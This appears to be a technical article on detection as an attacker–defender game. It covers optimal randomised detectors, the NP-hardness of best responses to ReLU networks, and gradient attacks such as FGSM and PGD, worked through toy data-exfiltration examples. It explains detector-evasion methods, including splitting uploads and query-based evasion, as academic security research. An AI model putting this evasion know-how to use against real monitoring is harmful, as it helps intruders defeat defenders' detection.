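# Approximate best responses for attackers facing neural-network detectors

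## Detection as a game between a defender and an attacker

Detectors are programs that watch a stream of events, such as network connections, card payments or emails, and pick out the ones worth a closer look. Many are classifiers learned from past data. Past data are a poor guide when some of the events come from people who know a detector is running and change their behaviour to get past it. Game theory offers a different measure, the payoff that the best possible attacker could obtain against the detector. Computing this payoff means solving the attacker's optimisation problem, which generally cannot be done exactly when the detector is a neural network. Analysts instead run an attack algorithm and use the action it returns, an approximate best response, in place of the true one.

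*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an intruder who has broken into an office computer and wants to copy a 100 MB file out of the network. The computer's owner has a Dropbox folder, so the intruder uploads the file through Dropbox. However, the owner rarely uses Dropbox, and never for large files. A monitoring system adds up the traffic every hour and looks for unusual totals, so uploading the whole file at once would stand out. Splitting it into small uploads makes the traffic less noticeable but takes longer, and the owner may upload something in the same hour and push the total up.

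Real intruders often make this trade. *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017, last revised September 2026), an entry in the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, lists more than a dozen groups and tools that do it. The hacking group APT28 split stolen archives into chunks smaller than 1 MB, LuminousMoth split files to stay under a 5 MB limit, and the tool StealBit lets its operator set the upload rate.

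### The detector, the attack and the payoff

Write x for the attacker's action. Here it is the amount uploaded in an hour; in general it is a list of numbers, one for each feature that the defender measures. A detector c gives every event x a number c(x) between 0 and 1, the probability that the defender inspects it. The reward R(x), which is never negative, is what the action is worth to the attacker if nobody catches it. The attacker's expected payoff is

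u(c, x) = (1 − probability of detection) × R(x).

If the defender sees exactly what the attacker did, the probability of detection is c(x). In the Dropbox case, the defender sees only the sum of two people's uploads, so the probability of detection is the average of c over the totals that might result.

A defender who inspected everything would always win, so the model must limit inspection. Petrova and colleagues cap false positives, the benign events that the defender inspects: the average of c over benign events may not exceed φ. Other models assign a cost to inspections. In *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025), the attacker chooses how long to take to steal a fixed amount of data, while the defender sets an alarm threshold between 1.5 and 3 standard deviations. The lowest threshold stops most of the theft but has a very high constant inspection cost, while the highest reduces that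 cost but lets the attacker steal more data.

With the cap, the defender's problem is:

choose c to minimise the maximum over x of u(c, x), subject to: average of c over benign events ≤ φ.

The payoff is a modelling choice. Under the formula above, a caught attacker gets nothing, which suits a spam filter because nobody reads the blocked message. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let the attacker keep R(x) in every case and subtract a fixed penalty on detection. They concede that this does not fit spam, but they have in mind fake news and malicious apps, where the harm is done before anyone takes the item down and a detected attacker loses only future earnings.

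### Why the defender moves first, and why it pays to randomise

The game framing began with spam filtering, in *Adversarial Classification* by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004). They gave the filter's owner a cost for each mistake and each feature measured, and the spammer a cost for each change to a message. They judged that finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone, was intractable in general because the number of possible strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features. They therefore allowed each side one move. The spammer responds optimally to an ordinary filter, and the filter's owner then responds to that spammer. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, used a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The learner commits to a model,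 anticipating that the adversary will observe it and alter the data in response. Both papers fixed the type of classifier in advance; Dritsoula and colleagues later let the defender pick any function from events to verdicts.

Giving the defender the first move is a cautious assumption about what the attacker knows. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, in *Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers*, justify it by Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographers' rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Brückner and Scheffer explain that a learner who plays a simultaneous-move equilibrium is safe only if the adversary plays it too, there is just one equilibrium, and the adversary has no information about the model. A spammer who sends test messages through the filter violates the last condition. Current work keeps the same order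 of play. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender picks which network nodes to protect, and the attacker sees the choice and computes the best route around them.

A defender can use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. The attacker may know the distribution but not which action will be drawn, so they can't be sure what will happen to the next upload. Durkota and colleagues show that an insider who knows a fixed threshold can upload exactly that amount in every time window and never raise an alarm, but a random threshold removes that guarantee. On upload records from 5,864 Google Drive users, the paper's randomised defences were up to 30% more effective than deterministic ones.

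*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) includes a short argument that randomising could never beat the best fixed configuration if the attacker learned the current draw before acting. If the draw stays hidden, the option to randomise can only help. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, note that a distribution may put all its weight on one classifier, so the best distribution is never worse than the best single classifier. They also give conditions under which it is strictly better. In their toy example, the error rate falls from 0.61 to 0.5 because each person trying to cheat has to choose which of two classifiers to fool. Keeping a single classifier secret can work even better against people acting alone, but that advantage disappears once they pool a few observations.

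A detector c that gives each event x a value c(x) between 0 and 1 is equivalent to a mixed strategy. Dritsoula and colleagues prove, for a finite set of possible events, that some random mixture of yes-or-no classifiers reproduces any such function. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, construct this mixture by drawing a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flagging every event for which c(x) is at least t. The designer can therefore work directly with c instead of the enormous set of classifiers.

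### Zero-sum and general-sum versions

The game of Petrova and colleagues is zero-sum, so whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. Real incentives rarely fit this model exactly, but some differences do not affect the attacker's best response. For instance, only the defender cares about false alarms. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026), the attacker falsifies road data to lengthen journeys, and the defender pays a penalty for each false alarm. That penalty depends only on the defender's own strategy, so it cannot change which attack is best. Dritsoula and colleagues use the same observation to add the false-alarm term to the attacker's payoff without changing any best response, and then solve the resulting zero-sum game. The order of play also matters less in such games. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the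 defender's equilibrium strategy in the simultaneous game is a min-max strategy, as it would be in the Stackelberg game.

The difficulty comes when the two sides value the attacks themselves differently. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of an email provider's wish to catch spam without blocking real mail. Brückner and Scheffer argue that a zero-sum model then makes the defender too pessimistic. In their general-sum model, two attacks may be equally good for the attacker but unequally bad for the defender, so the analyst needs to know which attacks reach the attacker's maximum payoff as well as the value of that maximum. Brückner and Scheffer assume that the attacker picks the tied attack that is worst for the defender. In a zero-sum game, the analyst needs only the maximum value, because tied attacks are equally bad for the defender.

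### Four quantities that contain the attacker's maximum

An action x is a best response to a detector c if no other allowed action gives the attacker a higher payoff than u(c, x). An ε-best response has a payoff within ε of that maximum. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition for zero-sum games with finitely many actions in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*. The value of the game, V, is the attacker's payoff when both sides play optimally, which is the lowest maximum payoff to which any permitted detector can limit the attacker.

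Exploitability measures how far a proposed solution is from optimal play. For a proposed detector c and mixture of attacks a, the attacker's possible gain from switching is the maximum over x of u(c, x), minus u(c, a). The defender's possible gain is u(c, a) minus the lowest payoff that any permitted detector allows against a. The sum of the two gains, which Fasoulakis and colleagues call the duality gap, is zero exactly when the proposal is an equilibrium. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define exploitability as this sum divided by the number of players, while Petrova and colleagues use the word for the attacker's best payoff against c, with nothing subtracted.

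All of these contain the same maximum, and an attack algorithm gives only a lower bound on it. Suppose the best attack on some detector is worth 5 and the algorithm returns one worth 4.6. That action is a 0.4-best response, but the analyst sees only the 4.6 and cannot tell that the gap is 0.4. Game researchers met this problem on a larger scale. Timbers and colleagues point out that one popular form of poker has around 10^160 decision points, so nobody can compute an exact best response to a poker program. Instead, they train an opponent to exploit the program and report how much the opponent wins.

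### One hill or many

Whether the attacker can find the maximum payoff depends on the payoff's shape. Suppose the attacker can measure only the local slope and follows it upward. If the payoff has a single peak, this leads to the maximum. If it has several, the search ends at a peak near the starting point, and the attacker can't tell from there whether a higher one exists.

A maximisation problem is convex if the line segment between any two allowed points stays within the allowed set, and the payoff along that segment never falls below the straight line joining the payoffs at its ends. Any local maximum is then a global maximum. In a non-convex problem, a local maximum may not be global.

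The early papers chose classifiers for which the attacker's best response was practical to compute. Brückner and Scheffer required the adversary's loss to be convex, which makes the best response unique in the space of features, so one can find it by solving a simple equation instead of searching. Dalvi and colleagues studied the discrete problem of choosing which words to change at the lowest cost. They showed that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. But their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up a separate score for each feature, so they could still compute the answer to any desired precision by dynamic programming. In general, a neural network neither makes the attacker's loss convex nor adds up separate scores for each feature.

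### A case with an exact answer

One version of the game needs no search at all. Let the defender observe the attacker's action x directly, and suppose the aim is to hold every attacker to a payoff of at most V. Then (1 − c(x)) × R(x) ≤ V for every x, which rearranges to c(x) ≥ 1 − V/R(x). Inspecting more often than this only adds false positives, and a probability cannot be negative, so the best detector is

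c(x) = max(1 − V/R(x), 0).

Petrova and colleagues derive this formula by following the approach of Dritsoula and colleagues. Take R(x) = x, with uploads between 0 and 10, and V = 3:

| Upload x | Probability of inspection | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 3 |

The defender never inspects uploads worth 3 or less. Above 3, the risk of inspection rises just fast enough to cancel the larger reward, so the attacker's expected payoff is constant and every upload in this range is a best response.

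Bisection can find the remaining unknown, V, because a lower V makes the detector stricter and increases false positives. The search starts with the interval from 0 (inspect everything of any worth) to the largest reward (inspect nothing). Each step computes the false-positive rate of the detector at the midpoint, then keeps the upper half of the interval if the rate exceeds φ and the lower half otherwise. For example, if benign uploads are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and φ is 0.05, V = 5 flags 15.3% of benign events, which is too many. V = 7.5 flags 3.4%, V = 6.25 flags 8.1%, and the search converges to about 7.0.

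That result is poor for the defender because benign users in this example upload large amounts as often as small ones. If benign upload sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, large uploads are rare, and the detector with V = 3 flags only about 1.1% of benign uploads. A fixed threshold with the same false-positive rate would be about 4.5, and an attacker who knew it would take that amount every time, 50% more than the randomised detector allows.

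The formula changes with the payoff. In the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, a caught attacker keeps the reward but takes a fixed penalty, so the inspection probability that makes the attacker indifferent rises linearly with the reward. If the penalty is 10 and the attacker's expected payoff is again held to 3, the defender inspects an action worth 10 with probability 0.7, as before, but inspects one worth 6 with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5. Dritsoula and colleagues also show that the defender loses nothing by using only random thresholds on the attacker's reward. With n possible attacks, this reduces the number of classifiers to consider from 2^n to n + 1.

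The derivation fails once the owner's uploads mix with the intruder's. A defender who sees a total of 6 cannot tell whether the intruder sent 6 or 1, and so cannot look up R(x). Each value of c also now affects many attacks. Petrova and colleagues offer two approaches. One is to divide the feature space into a grid and solve a linear program, whose size grows exponentially with the number of features. The other is to train a neural network as the detector. This can handle more features, but the attacker's payoff becomes a function of unknown shape, and the analyst has to search for its maximum.

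## Why the exact best response to a neural network is intractable

For some detectors, an attacker can write down the best response or get provably close to it, but no known method does either quickly for every neural network.

### Detectors with an easy best response

A linear detector gives each event a score w·x + b, which is a weighted sum of the event's features plus a constant, and inspects high-scoring events more often. Suppose the attacker has an event x in mind and can change it by any amount up to r without losing value. The lowest score within reach is

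w·x + b − r‖w‖\*,

where ‖w‖\*, the dual norm, measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on how the limit measures the change. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker moves every feature by r in the direction that lowers the score, and ‖w‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights. If the limit applies to the total change, the attacker spends all of it on the feature with the largest absolute weight, and ‖w‖\* is the size of that one weight. With weights 3, −1 and 2 and r = 0.5, the attacker can cut the score by 3 under the per-feature limit and by 1.5 under the total limit.

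The best response can still be tractable when the reward varies with x. The payoff is (1 − c(x)) × R(x). If both factors are positive and each is linear plus a constant, maximizing the logarithm of the payoff is a convex problem with the same solution. For example, with c(x) = x/10 and R(x) = x, the payoff rises to 2.5 at x = 5 and then falls.

The attacker may not need to see the detector. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies an attacker who can only submit events and watch whether the detector flags them. The attacker starts with a desired event that the detector flags and a harmless one that it does not, then looks for the unflagged event closest to the desired one. The method applies to detectors for which the flagged events or the unflagged events form a convex set. These include linear detectors, which Lowd and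 Meek had treated in 2005, and anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere.

Suppose the flagged set is convex and the cost of an evasion is the sum of the changes to each feature. The events that cost at most C form a diamond around the desired event, with two corners for each feature. The attacker queries the corners. If any corner is unflagged, it is an evasion that costs C. If the detector flags them all, it must also flag everything between them, so any evasion costs more than C. Either result tightens the bounds on the lowest evasion cost, and the attacker repeats the test with a new C between them. Starting from bounds of 1 and 16, five rounds are enough to get within 10% of the lowest cost. With ten features, that takes at most 100 queries. The attacker needs only one low-cost evasion, so it doesn't have to map the whole boundary, which could take exponentially many queries.

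In one special case, the whole game is tractable. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, note that games of the kind Brückner and Scheffer introduced are often NP-hard, but that the least-squares version is not. In that version, the learner predicts a number w·x. The adversary wants the prediction to equal a target z and pays γ times the squared size of the change to x. Setting the derivative to zero gives the adversary's best response:

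x′ = x + w (z − w·x) / (γ + ‖w‖²).

Substituting this formula leaves only the learner's optimization problem, which Wang and colleagues rewrite as a single semidefinite program, a standard type of convex problem. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) reduced the running time to roughly N/√ε for a solution within ε of the best, where N is the number of nonzero entries in the data. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) solves large problems faster still but leaves highly nonlinear predictors to future work.

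### A small network with two peaks

Most of the formal results concern networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(z, 0). Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. This makes the network a piecewise linear function of its input, and its slope can change only where some unit's output switches between zero and positive.

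Three hidden units are enough to mislead an attacker. Let x run from 0 to 10, let R(x) = x, and define detector A as

c(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x − 2) − 0.675 ReLU(x − 4) + 0.525 ReLU(x − 8).

| Upload x | Probability of inspection | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 3.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

A network might learn the dip at 8 if benign users often upload about that much, perhaps because of a scheduled backup. The attacker's payoff peaks at x = 2, where it is 2, and again at x = 8, where it is 5.6. Between these peaks, it falls to zero at x = 4. An attacker who starts below 4 and only takes small steps that increase the payoff stops at 2, leaving an attack gap of 3.6.

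The corner test of Nelson and colleagues fails here too. Suppose the defender flags every event with c(x) at least 0.5. The detector then flags 5 and 9 but not 8, so the flagged set is not convex. It leaves 2 and 8 unflagged but flags 4, so the unflagged set is not convex either.

Detector A is still easy to solve exactly. Its units switch on at 2, 4 and 8, which divides the range into four intervals. Within each interval c is linear, so the payoff has a single peak, and the attacker can choose the highest of the four. The same method works with more features, but the number of linear regions grows quickly. One hidden layer of 100 units creates at most 101 regions with one feature, 5,051 with two, and about 7 × 10^20 with twenty. If the units use a smooth curve instead of ReLU, there may be no linear regions to list.

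### How a detector can encode a logic puzzle

A cleverer algorithm might avoid checking every region, but complexity theory gives reason to doubt that one could work efficiently on all networks. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if the evidence for a "yes" can be checked quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP can be translated into it quickly. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, which would mean that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe this is false.

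3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Reachability for ReLU networks is the problem of deciding whether any allowed input leads to an output in a given set. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that this problem is also NP-complete.

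Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of Katz and colleagues' proof that the problem is NP-complete. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as evidence, without showing that a suitable input of manageable length always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on. Once the list is fixed, every unit is linear, and linear programming can quickly find an input or rule one out. The proof of NP-hardness relied on a component meant to admit only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also admitted everything in between.

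The simplest of the repaired constructions has one hidden layer. Give each of the n variables an input x_i between 0 and 1, and let

y(x) = Σ_i |x_i − ½| − Σ_j max(0, 1 − s_j(x)).

For each clause j, s_j adds up x_i for every plain variable and 1 − x_i for every negated one. Two ReLUs produce each absolute value. The first sum reaches its maximum, n/2, only if every input is 0 or 1. At such a point, the second sum is zero only if every clause contains at least one true term. So y can reach n/2 if and only if the formula has a solution. For example, if the formula is the single clause "A or not B or C", setting A false, B true and C false gives s = 0 and y = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Making A true raises y to 1.5.

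It takes one more step to turn this network into a detector. With m clauses, y always lies between −m and n/2, so

c(x) = (n/2 − y(x)) / (n/2 + m)

always lies between 0 and 1. If every action is worth 1 to the attacker, the best payoff is 1 exactly when the formula has a solution. An algorithm that could quickly compute the best response to any ReLU detector would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

The construction also shows how a local search gets stuck. At a point where every variable is 0 or 1 and exactly one clause is violated, y = n/2 − 1. A small change to a variable in the violated clause at best lowers the two sums by the same amount, and a small change to any other variable lowers y. No small step therefore improves the payoff, even if a perfect solution exists elsewhere.

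The problem remains hard under several restrictions on the attacker or the network. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for networks with two layers and one output, for every set of allowed inputs that contains an open region, however small, so limiting attackers to small changes does not make the problem tractable in general. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete with only four units per layer if the network can be deep. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier results showing that verification with smooth activations is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

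### Near-optimal attacks are hard to guarantee too

An attacker might settle for 95% of the maximum. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, constructs a network that shows why even this is intractable in general. For a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, the network's output M(x) at any 0-or-1 input is the number of clauses that the corresponding truth assignment satisfies. Any other input gives an output no higher than that of the 0-or-1 input it rounds to.

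Now suppose the detector is c(x) = 1 − M(x)/m and every action is again worth 1. The attacker's best payoff is then the largest share of clauses that can be true at once. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses a 2001 theorem by Johan Håstad, under which it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which at most 90% can be. An efficient attack that always achieved more than 90% of the best payoff would distinguish them.

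For other networks, no percentage is low enough to make the problem tractable. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, start from a different puzzle, which asks whether one can pick a node of each colour from a graph with k colours so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has one input per colour, whose value encodes the chosen node. Its output adds up narrow spikes of height 1, placed at input values that stand for real nodes and at pairs of values whose nodes share an edge. For k = 5 there are five inputs and ten pairs, so the total reaches 15 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 14 if it does not.

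The network subtracts 14, replaces negative values with zero, and uses the result as the probability that an action escapes inspection. If the puzzle has a solution, some action always escapes; otherwise, the detector always inspects every action. An attack algorithm guaranteed to achieve even 1% of the best payoff would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. When a solution exists, the payoff is zero and flat almost everywhere, so its slope rarely helps the attacker find a better action.

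Froese and colleagues also analyse the method of listing every linear region. Its running time grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with n units per hidden layer, ℓ layers and d features. They prove that, for a fixed depth, an exponent proportional to d is essentially unavoidable in the worst case. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and states that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Shallow networks are manageable when there are few features, but with unlimited depth the problem is NP-hard even for a single feature.

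These results concern the attacker's payoff. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, instead study the smallest total change that gets an event past a classifier, a quantity that can be found to within 10% for convex-inducing detectors. Their proof uses the Set Cover problem, which is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain every element of a list.

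The classifier has one input for each of the d sets, and every input starts at 0. Each element has a unit that turns positive only if the attacker raises the input of at least one set containing that element above 1 − 1/d. The classifier's output is the minimum over these units, so its decision changes only when the sets with raised inputs cover every element. The attacker must raise each of these inputs by almost 1, so the smallest total change that evades the classifier is about equal to the number of sets in the smallest cover.

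Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest cover within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Weng and colleagues extend this result to evasion, where n is the number of neurons. When n is 10,000, ln n is about 9.2, but that is not an exact limit for a network of that size because the theorem describes what happens as n grows. The proof counts a maximum over many inputs as one neuron. Building that maximum from ReLUs takes more neurons, which would weaken the constant but keep the logarithmic growth.

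### Training a robust detector is harder than attacking one

The defender has to choose a detector with the attacker's best response in mind. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compare the difficulty of attacking a classifier with that of training a robust one. They prove that deciding whether some small change to the input alters the classifier's answer is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers under the usual ways of measuring the change. Robust training involves deciding whether there are weights for which every small change leaves the answer the same.

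The extra "for every" moves the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that would be in NP if we could answer any NP question instantly. Marro and Lombardi prove that robust training is complete for this class, meaning as hard as any problem in it, even if the classifier has to be robust on only one input. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists consider unlikely, training for robustness is strictly harder than attacking.

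A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, so the problem is trivial unless the weights are restricted. The theorem therefore includes a test of which weights are valid. In the detection game, the cap on false positives serves a similar purpose.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking published defences, such as defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem cannot establish it. Poor testing by the defences' designers could also explain the failures.

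The defender can also reverse the asymmetry with Counter-Attack, a defence proposed by Marro and Lombardi. It attacks each incoming input to check whether a small change would alter the classifier's output. If the attack is exact, fooling the defence with changes larger than the size it checks is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, but the defender must solve an NP-hard problem for every input.

Wurm identifies a second reason why choosing weights is difficult. In a ReLU network, the weights multiply the inputs. The conditions are piecewise linear when only the inputs are unknown. If the weights are unknown too, the conditions contain products of unknowns, and verification becomes as hard as solving general polynomial systems over the real numbers, even in networks without ReLUs.

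### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A hardness theorem of this kind means that, if P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some networks. It does not show that those networks resemble detectors trained on real traffic. The proofs construct their networks to encode puzzles instead of training them. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without regard to how likely such networks are to arise naturally. A theorem about typical networks would need assumptions about the data and the training method, and would be very hard to prove.

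Soltanalian shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make the difficult networks easy, so their difficulty does not depend on exact, finely balanced weights. Noise does make some other problems easier, which helps explain why the simplex method for linear programming works well in practice. In a network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, the difference in maximum output between the solvable and unsolvable cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses m, as does the total effect of the noise. If the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, the difference remains with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8).

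Therefore, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. But the theorem still concerns worst-case starting networks, and Soltanalian says explicitly that it does not predict running times on trained networks.

The problem is provably easy for some networks. If a detector's output never falls when a feature rises, an attacker who cares only about avoiding inspection can lower every feature as far as possible. If every hidden unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, reachability becomes a linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, and Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. With k ReLUs, there are at most 2^k on/off patterns to check.

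Only the ReLUs that can switch on or off within the attacker's allowed set add to the number of activation patterns. If the attacker can make only small changes, many units in a large network may stay fixed. If only twenty units can switch, there are about a million patterns, which is feasible to check. Exact solvers take advantage of the fixed units to reduce their search.

A simple attack may find the exact best response even when computing it is intractable in general. On detector A, a hill-climbing attacker who starts from a random point reaches the higher peak 60% of the time. With ten random starts, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 10,000. But on the detector built from the graph puzzle, a random start almost always lands in a flat region where the payoff is zero. The theorems do not establish which of these two detectors a trained detector resembles.

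## Gradient attacks as the attacker's policy

A game analysis must specify the attacker's action for every detector the defender might choose. If analysts use a fixed attack algorithm to choose these actions, that algorithm is the attacker's policy, a rule A that maps any detector c to an action A(c). The analysts then replace the attacker's maximum payoff with u(c, A(c)) in every formula where it appears.

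Most of these policies follow the gradient, which is the list of the payoff's slopes with respect to each feature. Training a network also requires gradients, so the attacker can use the same software to compute them. The attacker must know the network's weights to do this, which the Stackelberg order of play already assumes. The policy includes every setting of the algorithm, such as the starting point, the step size and the number of steps. Changing any of these settings can change A(c) even if the detector stays the same.

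### The gradient, the step and the projection

By the product rule, the gradient of the attacker's payoff is

∇u(x) = (1 − c(x)) ∇R(x) − R(x) ∇c(x).

The first term moves x towards a larger reward, weighted by the chance of keeping it, and the second moves x towards less inspection, weighted by the reward at stake. In the Dropbox case, where the defender sees only the total, the attacker can draw a sample of the owner's likely uploads, add x to each, and average c and its gradient over the resulting totals.

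The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇u(x)).

Here sign replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0, so every feature with a nonzero slope moves by the full allowance ε. If the payoff were linear, this would be the exact best response under a per-feature limit, for the same reason as with a linear detector. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as a one-step attempt at the attacker's maximisation problem and projected gradient descent (PGD) as the stronger, multi-step version:

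x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α sign(∇u(x_t))).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π moves a point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. A full run goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting point and record its payoff.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move by α in the direction of its sign, or by a multiple of the gradient itself.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set.
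5. Compute the payoff there, and record the point if it is the best so far.
6. Repeat from step 2 until a set number of steps has passed or the payoff has stopped improving, then return the recorded point.

Projection is easy for simple limits. If each feature has its own range, the attacker moves any value outside its range to the nearest bound. If the limit is a straight-line distance from a starting event, the attacker moves back towards that event until the distance is within the limit. If the attacker can only add activity, they reset any feature that has fallen below its original value to that value. Features that must be whole numbers need other methods.

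Mądry and colleagues attacked images of handwritten digits with 40 steps of 0.01, where each pixel could change by up to 0.3. Over 40 steps a pixel can move at most 0.4, which is enough to reach either limit from its original value but not to cross the 0.6 between the two limits. A run with a bad random start may therefore end before it reaches a peak. They also ran attacks of 100 steps, which avoid this problem.

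### Six runs on detector A

Detector A is the three-unit ReLU network from the previous section. The attacker's payoff has peaks of 2 at x = 2 and 5.6 at x = 8, and falls to zero at x = 4. These runs all use the sign of the gradient and keep x between 0 and 10.

| Method | Start | Points visited | Best payoff after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step of 7 | 1 | 8 | 5.6 |
| FGSM, step of 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
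| FGSM, step of 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, steps of 0.3 | 1 | 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 1.9, 2.2, … | 1.98 |
| PGD, steps of 0.3 | 6 | 6.3, 6.6, …, 7.8, 8.1, 7.8, 8.1, … | 5.39 |
| PGD, steps of 3.4 | 1 | 4.4, 7.8, 10, 6.6, 10, 6.6, … | 5.19 |

With small steps from x = 1, PGD climbs to the lower peak and then moves back and forth across it. If the step shrinks over time, it settles at x = 2.

FGSM lands on the better peak only by luck, since the slope at x = 1 would be the same without the dip in inspections at 8. Any single step of between about 4.9 and 8.4 from x = 1 would have beaten small-step PGD, while a step of 3 lands where the detector inspects everything. From x = 3 the payoff slopes the other way, so a step of 7 leads to −4, which the projection changes to 0.

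The last run shows why the attacker should keep the best point it has visited. The run passes close to the better peak on its second step, then alternates between 10, where the payoff is zero, and 6.6, where the payoff is about 3. An attacker who returned the final point would get at least 40% less than the best payoff reached during the run.

### Choosing what to climb

The true payoff can be a poor objective for a gradient method. If the detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the chance of escape jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else, so the slope contains no information about how to escape. The attacker then has to maximize a surrogate loss instead.

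Even a detector that outputs probabilities can be nearly flat. Networks often end by turning a score z(x) into a probability with the sigmoid function, c = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The attacker wants a low score, and the strength of the gradient towards one depends on the objective:

| Quantity to maximise | Size of its gradient, as a multiple of ∇z | When c = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of escape, 1 − c | c(1 − c) | about 0.001 |
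| Cross-entropy, −log c | 1 − c | 0.001 |
| Log chance of escape, log(1 − c) | c | 0.999 |
| Margin, −z | 1 | 1 |

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training classifiers, and attackers often reuse it by trying to increase the detector's loss on a malicious event. For a detector with two classes, the gradients of all four objectives point in the same direction, so a method that uses only the gradient's sign would follow the same path with any of them in exact arithmetic. In single-precision arithmetic, however, a score of 18 gives a probability that rounds to exactly 1, so computing the first gradient from that probability gives zero. The weak gradients also matter when the attacker adds a reward term, which can outweigh them, or stops once the objective barely changes.

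With more than two classes, the choice of loss can change the direction too. Carlini and Wagner's loss compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with both this loss and cross-entropy against networks they had trained to resist attack. On the digits, 40 steps left the network 94.0% accurate with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 93.2% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR10, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger in both cases, but two networks are too few to establish a general rule.

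The attacker in a detection game also cares about the reward, and can include it by maximising R(x) − λc(x), where the penalty λ sets how much reward the attacker would give up to avoid inspection. A bad choice of λ changes which upload maximises this objective. On detector A, that upload is 10 if λ is below about 2.9, even though the defender always inspects an upload of 10. It is 8 for λ between about 2.9 and 20, and 2 for larger values.

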